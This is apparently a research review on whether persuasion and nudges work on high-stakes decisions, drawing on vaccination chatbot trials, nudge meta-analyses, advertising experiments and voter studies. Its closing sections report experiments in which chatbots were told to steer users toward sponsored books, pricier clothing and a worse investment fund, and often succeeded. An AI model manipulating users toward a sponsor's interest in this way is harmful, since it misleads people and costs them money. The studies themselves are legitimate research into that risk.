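Immediately afterwards, the chatbot's usual style raised intentions by 12 points compared with no message (d = 0.48), and its conversational style raised them by 8 points (d = 0.33). The leaflets did at least as well, raising intentions by 13 points. After 45 days, parents who had read the leaflets were still about 6 points ahead of the control group. The two chatbot groups were 3 to 4 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance.

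None of the groups reported significantly more vaccinations than the control group after 15 or 45 days. Sehgal and colleagues also found no detectable effect on much easier acts, such as clicking a link to book an appointment or giving part of the study payment to an immunisation charity. The effort of getting to a clinic therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The chatbots may still have increased vaccination. By Webb and Sheeran's average, behaviour changes a little over half as much as intentions, so a d of 0.48 for intentions would roughly predict a d of 0.26 for behaviour, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6. The measured odds ratio for the usual style after 45 days was 1.72, slightly higher than predicted. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 3.31, so the data are reasonably compatible with both no effect and a tripling of the odds.

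The follow-up may also have been too short. Co-author Alison Buttenheim says in a Penn Engineering news article, *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), that "it takes a lot to convert intention into action". Parents need time, money and access to a doctor, none of which the chatbot could give them. But the parents' intentions were already fading by day 45, so a longer follow-up might not have found a larger effect.

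A trial in China had a very different result. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (2025), Hou, Wu and colleagues gave parents of girls at ten middle schools two weeks' access to a chatbot that used GPT-4 and a database of checked information. Of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents who received the usual health promotion. In the chatbot group, 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the usual-promotion group.

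Most of the difference between the groups was in appointments, which parents reported in a survey. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the control group. Making an appointment is easier than keeping it, and a self-reported appointment is easier to exaggerate than a vaccination checked against records. Still, Hou and colleagues had a good reason to count appointments, since the version of the vaccine that most parents wanted was scarce and the wait could be six months or more.

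The chatbot had no detectable effect on how willing parents were to vaccinate. About 73% were willing at the start, and willingness fell slightly in both groups. So behaviour changed even though intentions, at least as the survey measured them, did not. Most likely, the chatbot prompted parents who were already willing to act, by answering their questions and sending them to a professional. The research team also sent the chatbot group a link every four days, which may simply have kept the vaccine on their minds, while the control group got no such reminders.

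The third trial, *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), involved 374 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong. The chatbot asked whether they planned to get a free pneumococcal vaccine. It showed people who were unwilling a video about the danger of the disease, showed those who were considering it a video about the vaccine's safety, and gave those who were ready the addresses of nearby clinics. It answered questions by matching keywords to prepared answers. A year after the sessions ended, 29.4% had been vaccinated, compared with 18.7% of a group whose chatbot sent everyone a standard video. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent in a receipt.

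| Trial | Willingness at the start | Contact | Measure of vaccination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | 27 out of 100 on average | One chat of at least 3 minutes | Parents' reports after 45 days | Odds ratios of 1.72 and 1.14, neither distinguishable from no effect |
| Hou and colleagues, HPV | About 73% willing | Two weeks' access, with reminders | Official records, plus reported bookings | 7.1% against 1.8% |
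| Wang and colleagues, pneumococcal | 62% had no plans for the next year | Up to four monthly sessions | Receipts a year after the sessions | 29.4% against 18.7% |
| Brown and colleagues, COVID-19 | All had accepted an earlier dose | Menu, plan and reminder | Government records after four weeks | 2.3% against 0.7% |

### Why the results differ

Hesitancy could explain the difference between the trials. The parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial were much more reluctant than the parents in China or the participants in Argentina. But most of the older people in Hong Kong also had no plans to get vaccinated, and the chatbot still raised their vaccination rate by about 11 percentage points. They had the advantage of a free vaccine and more than a year to change their minds.

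The length of contact explains less than it seems to. Parents in China had access to the chatbot for two weeks, but the typical parent logged in only once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the three-minute chats. In Hong Kong, people completed an average of 1.6 of the four sessions. However, parents in China could open the chatbot when they had a question, whereas Sehgal and colleagues' participants chatted because the study required it.

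Access is a better but incomplete explanation. The chatbots in Argentina and Hong Kong told people where to go, and the one in China could answer questions about clinics and appointments. In China, parents paid about $48 a dose for a domestic version of the vaccine and $183 for the imported one they preferred. LSHTM's *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a news release about the trial, reports the team's view that price, waiting times and uneven access often affect behaviour more than hesitancy does. Some parents evidently booked despite these barriers once they had the information.

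Neither the trial by Hou and colleagues nor the one by Wang and colleagues isolates the effect of a persuasive conversation. Hou and colleagues compared their chatbot with ordinary health promotion, so a leaflet and a few reminders might have done just as well. Wang and colleagues set a harder test by giving the control group a chatbot and a video. But they changed several things at once, so they can't tell whether the tailored videos or the instant answers made the difference.

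Human persuasion seems to have effects of a similar size. *Chatbot-Delivered Online Intervention to Promote Seasonal Influenza Vaccination During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes an earlier trial in Hong Kong in which medical students spoke to older people face to face. The flu vaccination rate was 33.6% among those they spoke to and 25% in the control group, a gap of about 9 percentage points.

By far the largest effect is in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, which reports that about 68% of South Asians in Hong Kong who used a chatbot got a flu vaccination within three months, compared with 2% of the control group. That 66-point gap is about six times the gap in Wang and colleagues' trial, so other researchers should repeat the study before anyone uses it to predict what chatbots can do.

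### An easy test and an unpleasant one

All of these trials concern a quick injection. Bowel cancer screening lets us compare an easy act with a more demanding one that has the same purpose. People can take a stool sample at home, while a colonoscopy means emptying the bowels with laxatives and having a doctor insert a camera. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) asked 915 American adults who had never been screened how likely they were to have each test within a year. Their answers averaged 32 out of 100 for the stool test and 31 for the colonoscopy.

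Participants then read a neutral story, an expert leaflet or a message GPT-4.1 had written for someone of their age and gender, or talked to a chatbot. Compared with the story, the AI message and the chatbot raised intentions to take a stool test by 13 to 14 points, and the leaflet raised them by 7.5. For colonoscopy, the AI message and the chatbot raised intentions more than the story did, but no more than the leaflet. The chatbot had no detectable advantage over the AI message, although people spent three minutes longer on it.

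The AI's advantage over the leaflet disappeared when the test was unpleasant, which seems to support the low-cost hypothesis. However, another analysis of the same trial fits the Campbell paradigm better. Among people who began at 50 or below, the chatbot multiplied the odds of ending above 50 by 5.4 for the stool test and by a similar 4.4 for the colonoscopy. Sehgal and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive.

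American guidelines accept either a stool test or a colonoscopy for people at average risk, so someone the chatbot had just persuaded to take a stool test had less reason to plan a colonoscopy. Sehgal and colleagues also measured only intentions, and it is much easier to intend to have a colonoscopy than to go through with it, which includes drinking a laxative beforehand. A cleaner experiment would offer each person only one of the tests and then check medical records to see who had it.

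## Do nudges still work on large decisions?

The vaccination chatbots in Argentina and Hong Kong worked partly by making it easier to get vaccinated. Behavioural scientists have long made actions easier without AI, and have tested such methods on decisions about pensions, university and housing as well as on fruit in cafeterias. Their trials are some of the best evidence on whether a nudge can change an important decision.

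### How large is the average nudge?

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43, which psychologists would call small to medium. That average was probably too high, because researchers and journals prefer to publish statistically significant results. A small study can reach significance only by finding a large effect, so small studies that find a modest effect or none tend to go unpublished.

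Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for publication bias, and the average effect fell to 0.04. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, they found an average effect of 0.11 and weak evidence that the average nudge has any effect. For nudges about money, they found strong evidence that the average effect is zero.

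*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026), which re-analyzes the same data, objects that the correction assumes true effects are spread symmetrically. If they were, an average near zero would mean that almost half of all nudges backfire, yet 91% of the estimates are positive. Researchers may have left many backfiring nudges unpublished, or most nudges may do very little while a few do a lot. The data fit both explanations. Using its own method, Replication Index estimates that the positive results average d = 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

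*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses the complete trial records of two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services, so there is no need to guess at missing results. In 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of academic papers. The base rates were about 17% and 26%, so the odds ratios are roughly 1.1 and 1.5.

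DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. The typical academic nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, and the typical government one had about 10,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academics used personal contact more often, while the government teams mostly relied on letters and emails.

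When DellaVigna and Linos asked experts to predict the government result, the median guess was too high, at 4 points, although people who design nudges for a living came close with 1.95. Anyone who extrapolates from published AI experiments could make the same mistake. The fundraising experiment was much larger than the typical academic nudge study, so its result is less likely to be a fluke. But its participants had agreed to sit down and chat, which a city sending postcards can't count on.

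Few of the government trials concerned large decisions. For example, one city sent a postcard urging people to repair their homes, and one letter encouraged members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. The teams also had little freedom to change defaults, which tend to have larger effects than other nudges, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default.

### Pensions

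Many US employers offer a pension plan called a 401(k). Under automatic enrolment, new employees join the plan unless they opt out. The same inertia that makes most attempts to change behaviour fail then helps keep them saving.

The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published an influential study of automatic enrolment in retirement plans in 2001, and later research has confirmed that it greatly increases the share of employees who contribute. But many people join without it. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that about 55% of workers hired before one employer introduced automatic enrolment were in the plan by the second month, and 80% by the twentieth. Participation among those hired afterwards eventually reached about 100%.

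The effect on savings is much smaller than the effect on enrolment. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies did, gives an estimate that these policies raise savings by 2.6% of income. Following people for longer and counting their withdrawals reduces the estimate to 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

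Several things reduced the effect. Employees who had to enroll themselves raised their contributions faster and partly caught up. Many employees in plans with automatic increases declined them. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase. People also changed jobs often, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. When they left a firm, they cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Choi and colleagues point out that automatic policies raise contributions most among people with little motivation to save, who may well spend the money when they get the chance.

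Nine firms is a small sample, but the pattern fits the worry about half-hearted signatures in the petition experiments. The default enrolled people in the plan without making them want to save. It worked on a high-stakes outcome only because enrolling took no effort. No such default exists for resigning or leaving a partner, since someone who does nothing stays in the job or relationship.

### University and housing

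Going to university takes years of effort, and the choice of university can affect a person's earnings for life. Bright students from poor families often don't apply to selective universities, even when they would pay little or nothing. The economist Kelli Bird and colleagues reported in 2021 that mass campaigns reminding students to apply for financial aid had no effect on enrolment.

A letter from the University of Michigan did much better. In a trial of the university's HAIL scholarship, it promised high-achieving students from low-income families free tuition if they got in. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the letter guaranteed in advance the grants that students would have qualified for anyway, without increasing the aid on offer. *Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) found that the offer made students 21 percentage points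 more likely to enrol at one of the university's campuses. That is about as large as the effect of the AI chats on petitions, though enrolling is far more demanding.

However, the letter mainly attracted students who would otherwise have gone to another college. The result is therefore weak evidence that a letter can persuade people to go to college if they were not already planning to.

A second trial suggests why the promise worked. The university sent 600 students the guarantee, which required no financial aid forms. Another 600 got a letter saying that tuition would be free if their family earned less than $65,000 and had less than $50,000 in assets. For a family within those limits, both letters meant free tuition. According to The Hechinger Report's *Study finds guaranteed free tuition lures low income students*, 63% of the first group applied and about a quarter enrolled, while fewer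 than half of the second group applied. Students had to trust the conditional offer and then prove that they qualified. In *Power of Certainty*, Burland, Dynarski and colleagues describe applying for aid as a paperwork process that lasts months.

The guarantee is arguably more than a nudge. It does not change the expected price, but it removes the risk of a large bill, which has value to a family without savings.

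Moving home is another large decision with many practical obstacles. In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, an experiment in the Seattle area, the economist Peter Bergman and colleagues offered low-income families with rent vouchers personal help with finding homes, dealing with landlords and paying costs such as deposits. The families who got this help were much more likely to move to neighbourhoods where children from poor families tend to do well in later life. Many of the other families presumably wanted to live there too, but it is hard to rent a flat with a poor credit record and no deposit.

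### Tossing a coin over a job or a relationship

Pension defaults and tuition guarantees move people toward choices that most regard as sensible. Levitt's coin-toss experiment tested a push with no reason behind it, on decisions that could go either way. Visitors to his website chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and estimated how likely they were to make the change. They could name a friend to confirm later what they had done. The site then tossed a virtual coin and told them either to make the change within two months or to leave things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed them after two months and after six.

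He had outsiders rate how important each decision was. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people whose coin toss came up in favor of a change and people whose toss came up against it.

| Decision | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Quit a job | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Break up | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| Go back to school | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| Start a business | 16.8 | 7.7 |
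| Move | 0.4 | 8.7 |
| All important decisions | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Go on a diet | 48.8 | 47.1 |
| Dye hair | 31.5 | 14.8 |
| Break a bad habit | 60.7 | 38.4 |
| All less important decisions | 36.4 | 29.5 |

The figures for single decisions are imprecise. After two months, the true effect on quitting a job could plausibly be between about 2 and 10 points. Overall, though, the coin clearly had less influence on important decisions, about a third as much as on less important ones.

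This is one of the few direct comparisons of the same push at different stakes, and the push seems to have been weaker for important decisions. If about half of the volunteers made the change in each case, the odds ratio after two months was about 4.6 for less important decisions and 1.6 for important ones. A threshold model with a constant push predicts the same ratio for both. Part of the difference may come from what Levitt counted. For things like breaking a habit, he asked only whether people had tried, which takes less commitment than resigning from a job. Friends reported that only 21% of those who said they had tried had succeeded after two months.

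The volunteers' forecasts of whether they would make a change were a poor guide to who was open to influence. Levitt found that the coin toss had an effect however likely people had said they were to change, though the effect was smallest among those who thought a change unlikely. Even among those who said they were certain to make the change, about 80% did so when the toss came up in favor and fewer than half when it didn't. People who say they have made up their minds may still be nearly undecided, at least among those who choose to toss a coin.

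The main reason not to generalise from this is that the participants selected themselves. Most came through Levitt's *Freakonomics* podcast, blog and social media, and tended to be young, male and well educated. They were also already torn about their decisions, and Levitt urged them to follow the coin. On important decisions, the effect was 17 points among people who had said they were likely to follow it and 6 points among those who had said they weren't.

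Attrition is a smaller problem. About 62% of the tosses led to a completed survey after two months, and people who had obeyed the coin may have been more likely to reply. Among people whose friends said they had followed the coin, 86% had answered the survey, compared with 80% of those whose friends said they hadn't. Levitt calculates that this could account for about a fifth of the effect, which would reduce the 11 points to about 9.

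Volunteers may also have lied about following the coin. Among those whose friends also reported, 61% said after two months that they had followed it, compared with 58% according to their friends. After six months the two figures were almost the same. The close match is reassuring, although some friends will have known only what the volunteer told them. Levitt considers his estimates an upper bound on the coin's influence, and the effect on the general public would surely be much smaller.

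He suggests that some people were glad to give up control because it spared them the regret of having chosen badly. If so, a clear answer might be enough to influence someone who is torn, even without good arguments. In Levitt's study this seems to have done little harm. People whose coin toss came up for making an important change were happier six months later, on average, than people whose toss came up for staying put. But the coin toss was random, whereas a company that wants to sell a course to people who quit their jobs has a reason to encourage quitting.

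### Do people reason better when more is at stake?

If people thought much more clearly about large decisions, tricks that work on small ones might fail. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget can fund very high stakes. Some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer, and others could earn $130, more than their typical monthly income.

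One problem was to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has the disease. Among women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The chance is only about 8%, because far more women are healthy than have cancer, but most people guess much higher. Other problems tested logical reasoning, resistance to an obvious but wrong answer, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

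With the large bonus, students took about 40% longer to answer but did barely any better. Error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. Scores improved significantly only on the questions with a tempting wrong answer, and by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people with a background in experimental economics to predict the results. These forecasters expected the large bonus to improve performance by 25% over the small one. Extra effort evidently didn't give the students the right way of looking at the problem.

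A persuader who uses misleading statistics could therefore succeed even when someone's health or savings are at stake. But the students had to answer immediately and alone, whereas a real patient can wait a week and ask a doctor. High stakes may protect people mainly by making them seek help, and that does little good if the helper is misleading them.

Stakes do change what people choose when there is no correct answer. Enke and colleagues cite experiments in which people played the ultimatum game more selfishly when the sums were large. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. An AI that gets people to give away part of a £1 bonus may therefore be much less effective with £1,000, even if an AI that misleads them about a risk is equally effective at either amount.

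### Which of these could an AI supply?

The successful interventions mostly reached people who already leaned towards acting or were undecided. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* worked with families who were looking for a home, and the Michigan letter went to excellent students. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on reasoning and emotion, notes that the effect of a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option. Many such people will bring up the decision with a chatbot themselves, so it doesn't have to search for them. Unlike the sender of a mass mailing, it may also be able to tell from their messages how close they are to acting.

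AI's ability to remove obstacles is harder to judge. A chatbot can explain a financial aid form, compare neighbourhoods or draft a letter to a landlord, and it can do so for millions of people more cheaply than any team of advisers could. But it can't waive tuition fees or pay a deposit unless an institution gives it the authority and the money. The Michigan trials suggest that this limit matters a great deal. An AI could have explained the conditional offer perfectly, but the student would still have had to prove their family's income and wait for a decision.

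A chatbot's lack of institutional power would do little to limit its influence when the harmful act is easy, such as stopping a medicine or transferring savings.

A conversation alone rarely benefits from inertia, because the person still has to act afterward and most people put things off. Inertia can help when the AI is able to act for the user. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their money might approve a monthly transfer once and never look at it again, much as employees stay in a pension plan they didn't choose. The influence then comes from the permission to act and from whoever sets the defaults, so experiments that measure how persuasive a chatbot's arguments are would miss it.

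The pension results also suggest that such influence would often fade, as people opt out, catch up or take their money back. The savers had years to do this, but someone who has resigned or sent their savings to a fraudster may not get the chance.

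## Does advertising that wins clicks also win purchases?

Most nudge trials measure a single outcome, such as enrolling in a pension plan. Advertisers often record several responses to the same message, from a visit to a web page to a purchase that costs hundreds of dollars. They also experiment on millions of people at a time, so advertising provides the largest body of evidence on whether a message that influences a low-stakes choice also influences a higher-stakes one.

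Marketers call the route to a sale a purchase funnel. Many people see an ad, fewer click on it, fewer still register or put something in their basket, and very few buy. The funnel narrows with or without advertising, since most people who visit a shop's website leave without buying. Researchers measure an ad's effect at each stage by its lift, the relative increase over a control group. If 100 people in a million would buy a pair of shoes without the ad and 125 would buy them with it, the lift is 25%, although the ad raises the purchase rate by only 0.0025 percentage points.

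### From page views to purchases

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, analysed 15 experiments that companies ran on Facebook in 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million American users. Facebook withheld each campaign from a randomly chosen group of users. Code on the companies' websites recorded who reached certain pages, whether or not they clicked on an ad. Six of the experiments measured both purchases and an earlier step.

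| Campaign | Lift in page views | Lift in registrations | Lift in purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | not measured | 630% | 25% |
| Financial services | 994% | not measured | 1% (could be chance) |
| Online shop A | 228% | 340% | 153% |
| Online shop B | not measured | 27% | −1% (could be chance) |
| Online shop C | not measured | 85% | 34% |
| Technology company | not measured | 6% (could be chance) | 1.5% (could be chance) |

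The lift in purchases was the smallest in each of the six. The financial company's ads brought roughly eleven times as many people to its page but had no detectable effect on purchases.

Because these acts are so rare, a constant push in the logistic model would have produced roughly the same lift at every stage, so the push seems to have been weaker for purchases. Gordon and colleagues point out that people can usually view a page or register without paying. But they also note that some pages may have been closely tied to the campaign. People who never saw the ads would probably not have found such a page, but they could still buy from a shop they already knew. That would inflate the lift in page views even if cost made no difference, and the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

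*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a much larger follow-up, analysed 663 Facebook experiments and found a gentler decline. The median lift was 29% for early steps such as viewing a product, 18% for middle steps such as adding it to a basket, and 5% for final steps, which were mostly purchases. The median effects were about 30, 10 and 2 extra people per 10,000 who saw the ads. Companies chose which steps to measure, so the three medians come from partly different campaigns.

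Ads also attract visitors who are less likely to buy than a site's usual visitors. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, studied 432 experiments on Google's display network and found that a 10% increase in visitors typically came with only about a 5.8% increase in buyers. Suppose a fifth of a site's usual visitors buy something, and an ad brings in 1,000 more people. The advertiser might expect 200 more buyers but would get about 116.

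This supports the worry that an AI chat could win half-hearted petition signatures, although the drop in follow-through is moderate. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for petitions, but if it did, signers persuaded by a chatbot would still be more than half as likely as other signers to take further action.

Some ads only make people act sooner. In 32% of the Google campaigns, part of the gain in visits disappeared after the ads stopped, which suggests that some people had just moved their visits earlier. A chatbot might likewise hasten a resignation that would have happened anyway.

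Clicks can also understate an ad's effect. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) note in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that ads can increase purchases in physical shops by people who never click.

### Why effects on purchases are hard to detect

Even large companies often can't tell whether their ads are profitable. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 experiments by American retailers and financial firms, most of which reached millions of customers. For the median campaign, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so the company could not tell a large loss from a large profit.

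The returns to advertising are hard to measure because most people buy nothing from a given shop in a given fortnight, while a few spend a lot. An earlier version of the work, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), gives a typical example. Customers spend $7 each on average, with a standard deviation of $75. A campaign costs 14 cents per person and raises sales by 35 cents per person, or 5%. If half of that is profit, the company earns 17.5 cents for every 14 it spends, an excellent return of 25%.

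To detect the 35 cents, the company compares average sales in two groups of N people. The standard error, a measure of how far the difference between the groups typically strays by chance, is

SE = σ × √(2/N)

where σ is the standard deviation of sales. With 100,000 people in each group, this is 75 × √(2/100,000), or about 34 cents, almost as much as the effect itself. The company would fail to detect its successful campaign 74% of the time. With a million people in each group, the error falls to about 11 cents and the company would detect the effect about 95% of the time.

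Advertising returns are even harder to measure when the purchase is a bigger commitment. A person either opens a brokerage account and becomes a lucrative customer for years, or doesn't and brings in nothing. Cars are similar. Lewis and Rao calculate that to distinguish a 10% return from no return, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median experiment on new accounts 1,241 times larger.

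Ads may still have worked even when a study finds no effect on an expensive purchase. Similarly, AI chats might influence resignations even if a study found no effect.

Comparing people who happened to see an ad with people who didn't fails to show how much the ad increased purchases, because platforms try to show ads to the people most likely to buy. For one of the 15 Facebook campaigns, Gordon and colleagues found that this comparison gave a 4,074% lift in purchases, while the experiment gave 2.4%. Statistical corrections help but can still leave large errors. In *Close Enough?*, the better of two methods used more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user and still put the median lift for final steps at 24%, almost five times the true figure. A survey finding that heavy chatbot users leave their partners more often would be similarly weak evidence that chatbots break up relationships,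 since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more.

### Groceries and cars

Television ads have small effects too. In a 2021 study of 288 packaged-goods brands, the marketing researchers Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated that doubling television advertising would raise sales by about 1% for the median brand. Some brands do much better, and AdExchanger's *How often does advertising really pay off* reports that at least 11.2% of the 288 brands had a clearly positive long-term return.

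A 2011 meta-analysis by Raj Sethuraman, Gerard Tellis and Richard Briesch found that, on average, a 1% increase in advertising went with a 0.12% increase in sales in the short term. The response was stronger for durable goods, such as cars and fridges, than for goods that people use up quickly, such as soap. This counts against the assumption that influence must weaken as prices rise. However, most of the underlying studies were not experiments, so the average may well be too high, and companies may advertise cars at times when people are buying them anyway.

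One likely explanation is that a car ad rarely has to persuade anyone to buy a car. People whose old car has broken down have already made the expensive decision to replace it, and the ad only has to sway which model they choose. They may also pay more attention to car ads than to soap ads, because they know little about the current models and a mistake would be costly.

Changing which option someone chooses is very different from persuading them to act at all. The Michigan scholarship letter mostly redirected students who were going to college anyway. A chatbot might also redirect someone who has already decided to invest an inheritance or find a new doctor, even if it could not have persuaded them to do either.

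### Matching ads to personality

An AI that knows its user could tailor its message to them, and advertisers have tried a simpler version of this. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred people's personalities from the pages they had liked and showed them different ads for the same product. For example, extraverts and introverts saw different ads for the same cosmetics. Ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't.

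Here purchases rose at least as much as clicks in percentage terms, but very few people bought anything. The cosmetics campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 people. If matching raises purchases by half, that is roughly one extra sale for every 20,000 people who see a matching ad.

Even this estimate may be too high. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that nobody had randomly assigned people to the ads. Facebook's system looks for the users in each audience who are most likely to respond, so the matched and mismatched ads may have reached different kinds of people. Matz and colleagues answered that this was very unlikely to explain their results. They may be right about the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain because the Facebook experiments show that the selection of viewers can greatly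 distort estimates. The campaigns also advertised only cosmetics and mobile games, so they didn't test whether matching would help with a large purchase.

### Voters

Voting for one candidate takes no more effort than voting for another, yet campaigns struggle to change people's choice. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect, but it faded. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

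Later studies mostly refine this conclusion. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 survey experiments in which 34,000 people watched presidential campaign ads and then answered questions. The ads slightly changed how people viewed the candidates, but they changed voting intentions by only about 0.7 percentage points, an effect that could have been due to chance. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw reported in 2022 that television advertising wins votes, and that it wins more in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Voters usually know much less about candidates for lower offices.

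These results suggest that cost alone doesn't determine how easily people can be influenced. A committed Republican is far from the threshold for voting Democrat, even though doing so would cost nothing. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar $30,000 cars may be very close to the threshold for buying either.

### Chatbots that sell

Companies have begun to put advertising inside chatbots. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT (Schneier on Security, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*). Unlike a banner ad, a chatbot can ask what someone wants, answer objections and present a sponsored recommendation as impartial advice.

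In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to each choose a free book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Even with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% did, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

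The participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Only 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created real interest, because people it had persuaded valued their books as much as people who had chosen more freely. That is a fair reading, but although the chatbot nearly tripled the choice of sponsored books, it did not make people detectably more willing to give up a dollar for one. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2.

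If a third of customers buy whatever they have picked, a company that earns money only from certain books could still gain a great deal by changing what they pick. Revealing which books were sponsored also had a fairly small effect. After the researchers did so, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by about 1 point in the search group.

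Another experiment did find an effect on spending. Zac and Gal gave 265 people a real budget of €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Participants who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products spent over €1 more on average than those who used ordinary search, but the clothes they chose had no better customer ratings. People who used the chatbots also reported lower trust than those who searched. A chatbot may therefore influence spending even when people trust it less, perhaps because it determines which products they see.

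An extra euro is about 7% of the budget, and 7% of the price of a car or a kitchen would be a lot of money. But the participants had come to the laboratory to buy clothes, so they didn't have to decide whether to shop at all. They were also spending money the researchers had given them, and people are probably more careful with their own savings.

### A worse fund on a chatbot's advice

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a University of Bayreuth study (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), comes closer to a decision that matters. Participants set up a savings plan with six payments into a made-up share index. They had 100 units of play currency for each payment and first decided how much of it to invest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the index. One charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final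 value.

The better fund depends on the amount invested. Someone who invests all 100 units each time has 98 left after the first fund's charge and about 89 after its 9% fee, before any growth. The second fund leaves them with 94 after its charge and about 91 after its fee. Someone who invests 50 ends up with about 44 in the first fund and 43 in the second. The index multiplies both figures equally, so market movements don't change which fund is better. A choice can therefore be identified as a mistake without knowing the person's appetite for risk.

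Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. When a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini recommended the better fund, 87% chose it. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the worse fund, 34% chose the better one.

Another group knew that the chatbot came from their "bank", which might profit from their choice, but it influenced them just as much. Other participants acted as advisers and earned a commission if they succeeded in steering people, which they did less effectively than the chatbot. With their advice, 80% chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it and 49% still chose it when the adviser promoted the worse one, compared with 90% and 35% for the bank's chatbot. Professional financial advisers were more effective than these participants but less effective than the chatbot.

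Financial knowledge gave limited protection against misleading AI advice. People who invested larger amounts tended to know more about finance, and 87% of them chose correctly on their own, according to idw's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about the study. With misleading AI advice, fewer than half did. But the 87% may overstate how well they understood the fees. Only 28% of people who invested smaller amounts chose correctly without advice, so most people in both groups picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happened to be the right choice for the larger investors.

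Participants had real money to invest, unlike the hypothetical £1,000 in Google DeepMind's investment task, but only the equivalent of £1.50. Based on the fees and the index's average growth, choosing the worse fund cost them less than 9p on average, even at the amount where the choice mattered most, and many people would not spend ten minutes checking an adviser's sums to save that little.

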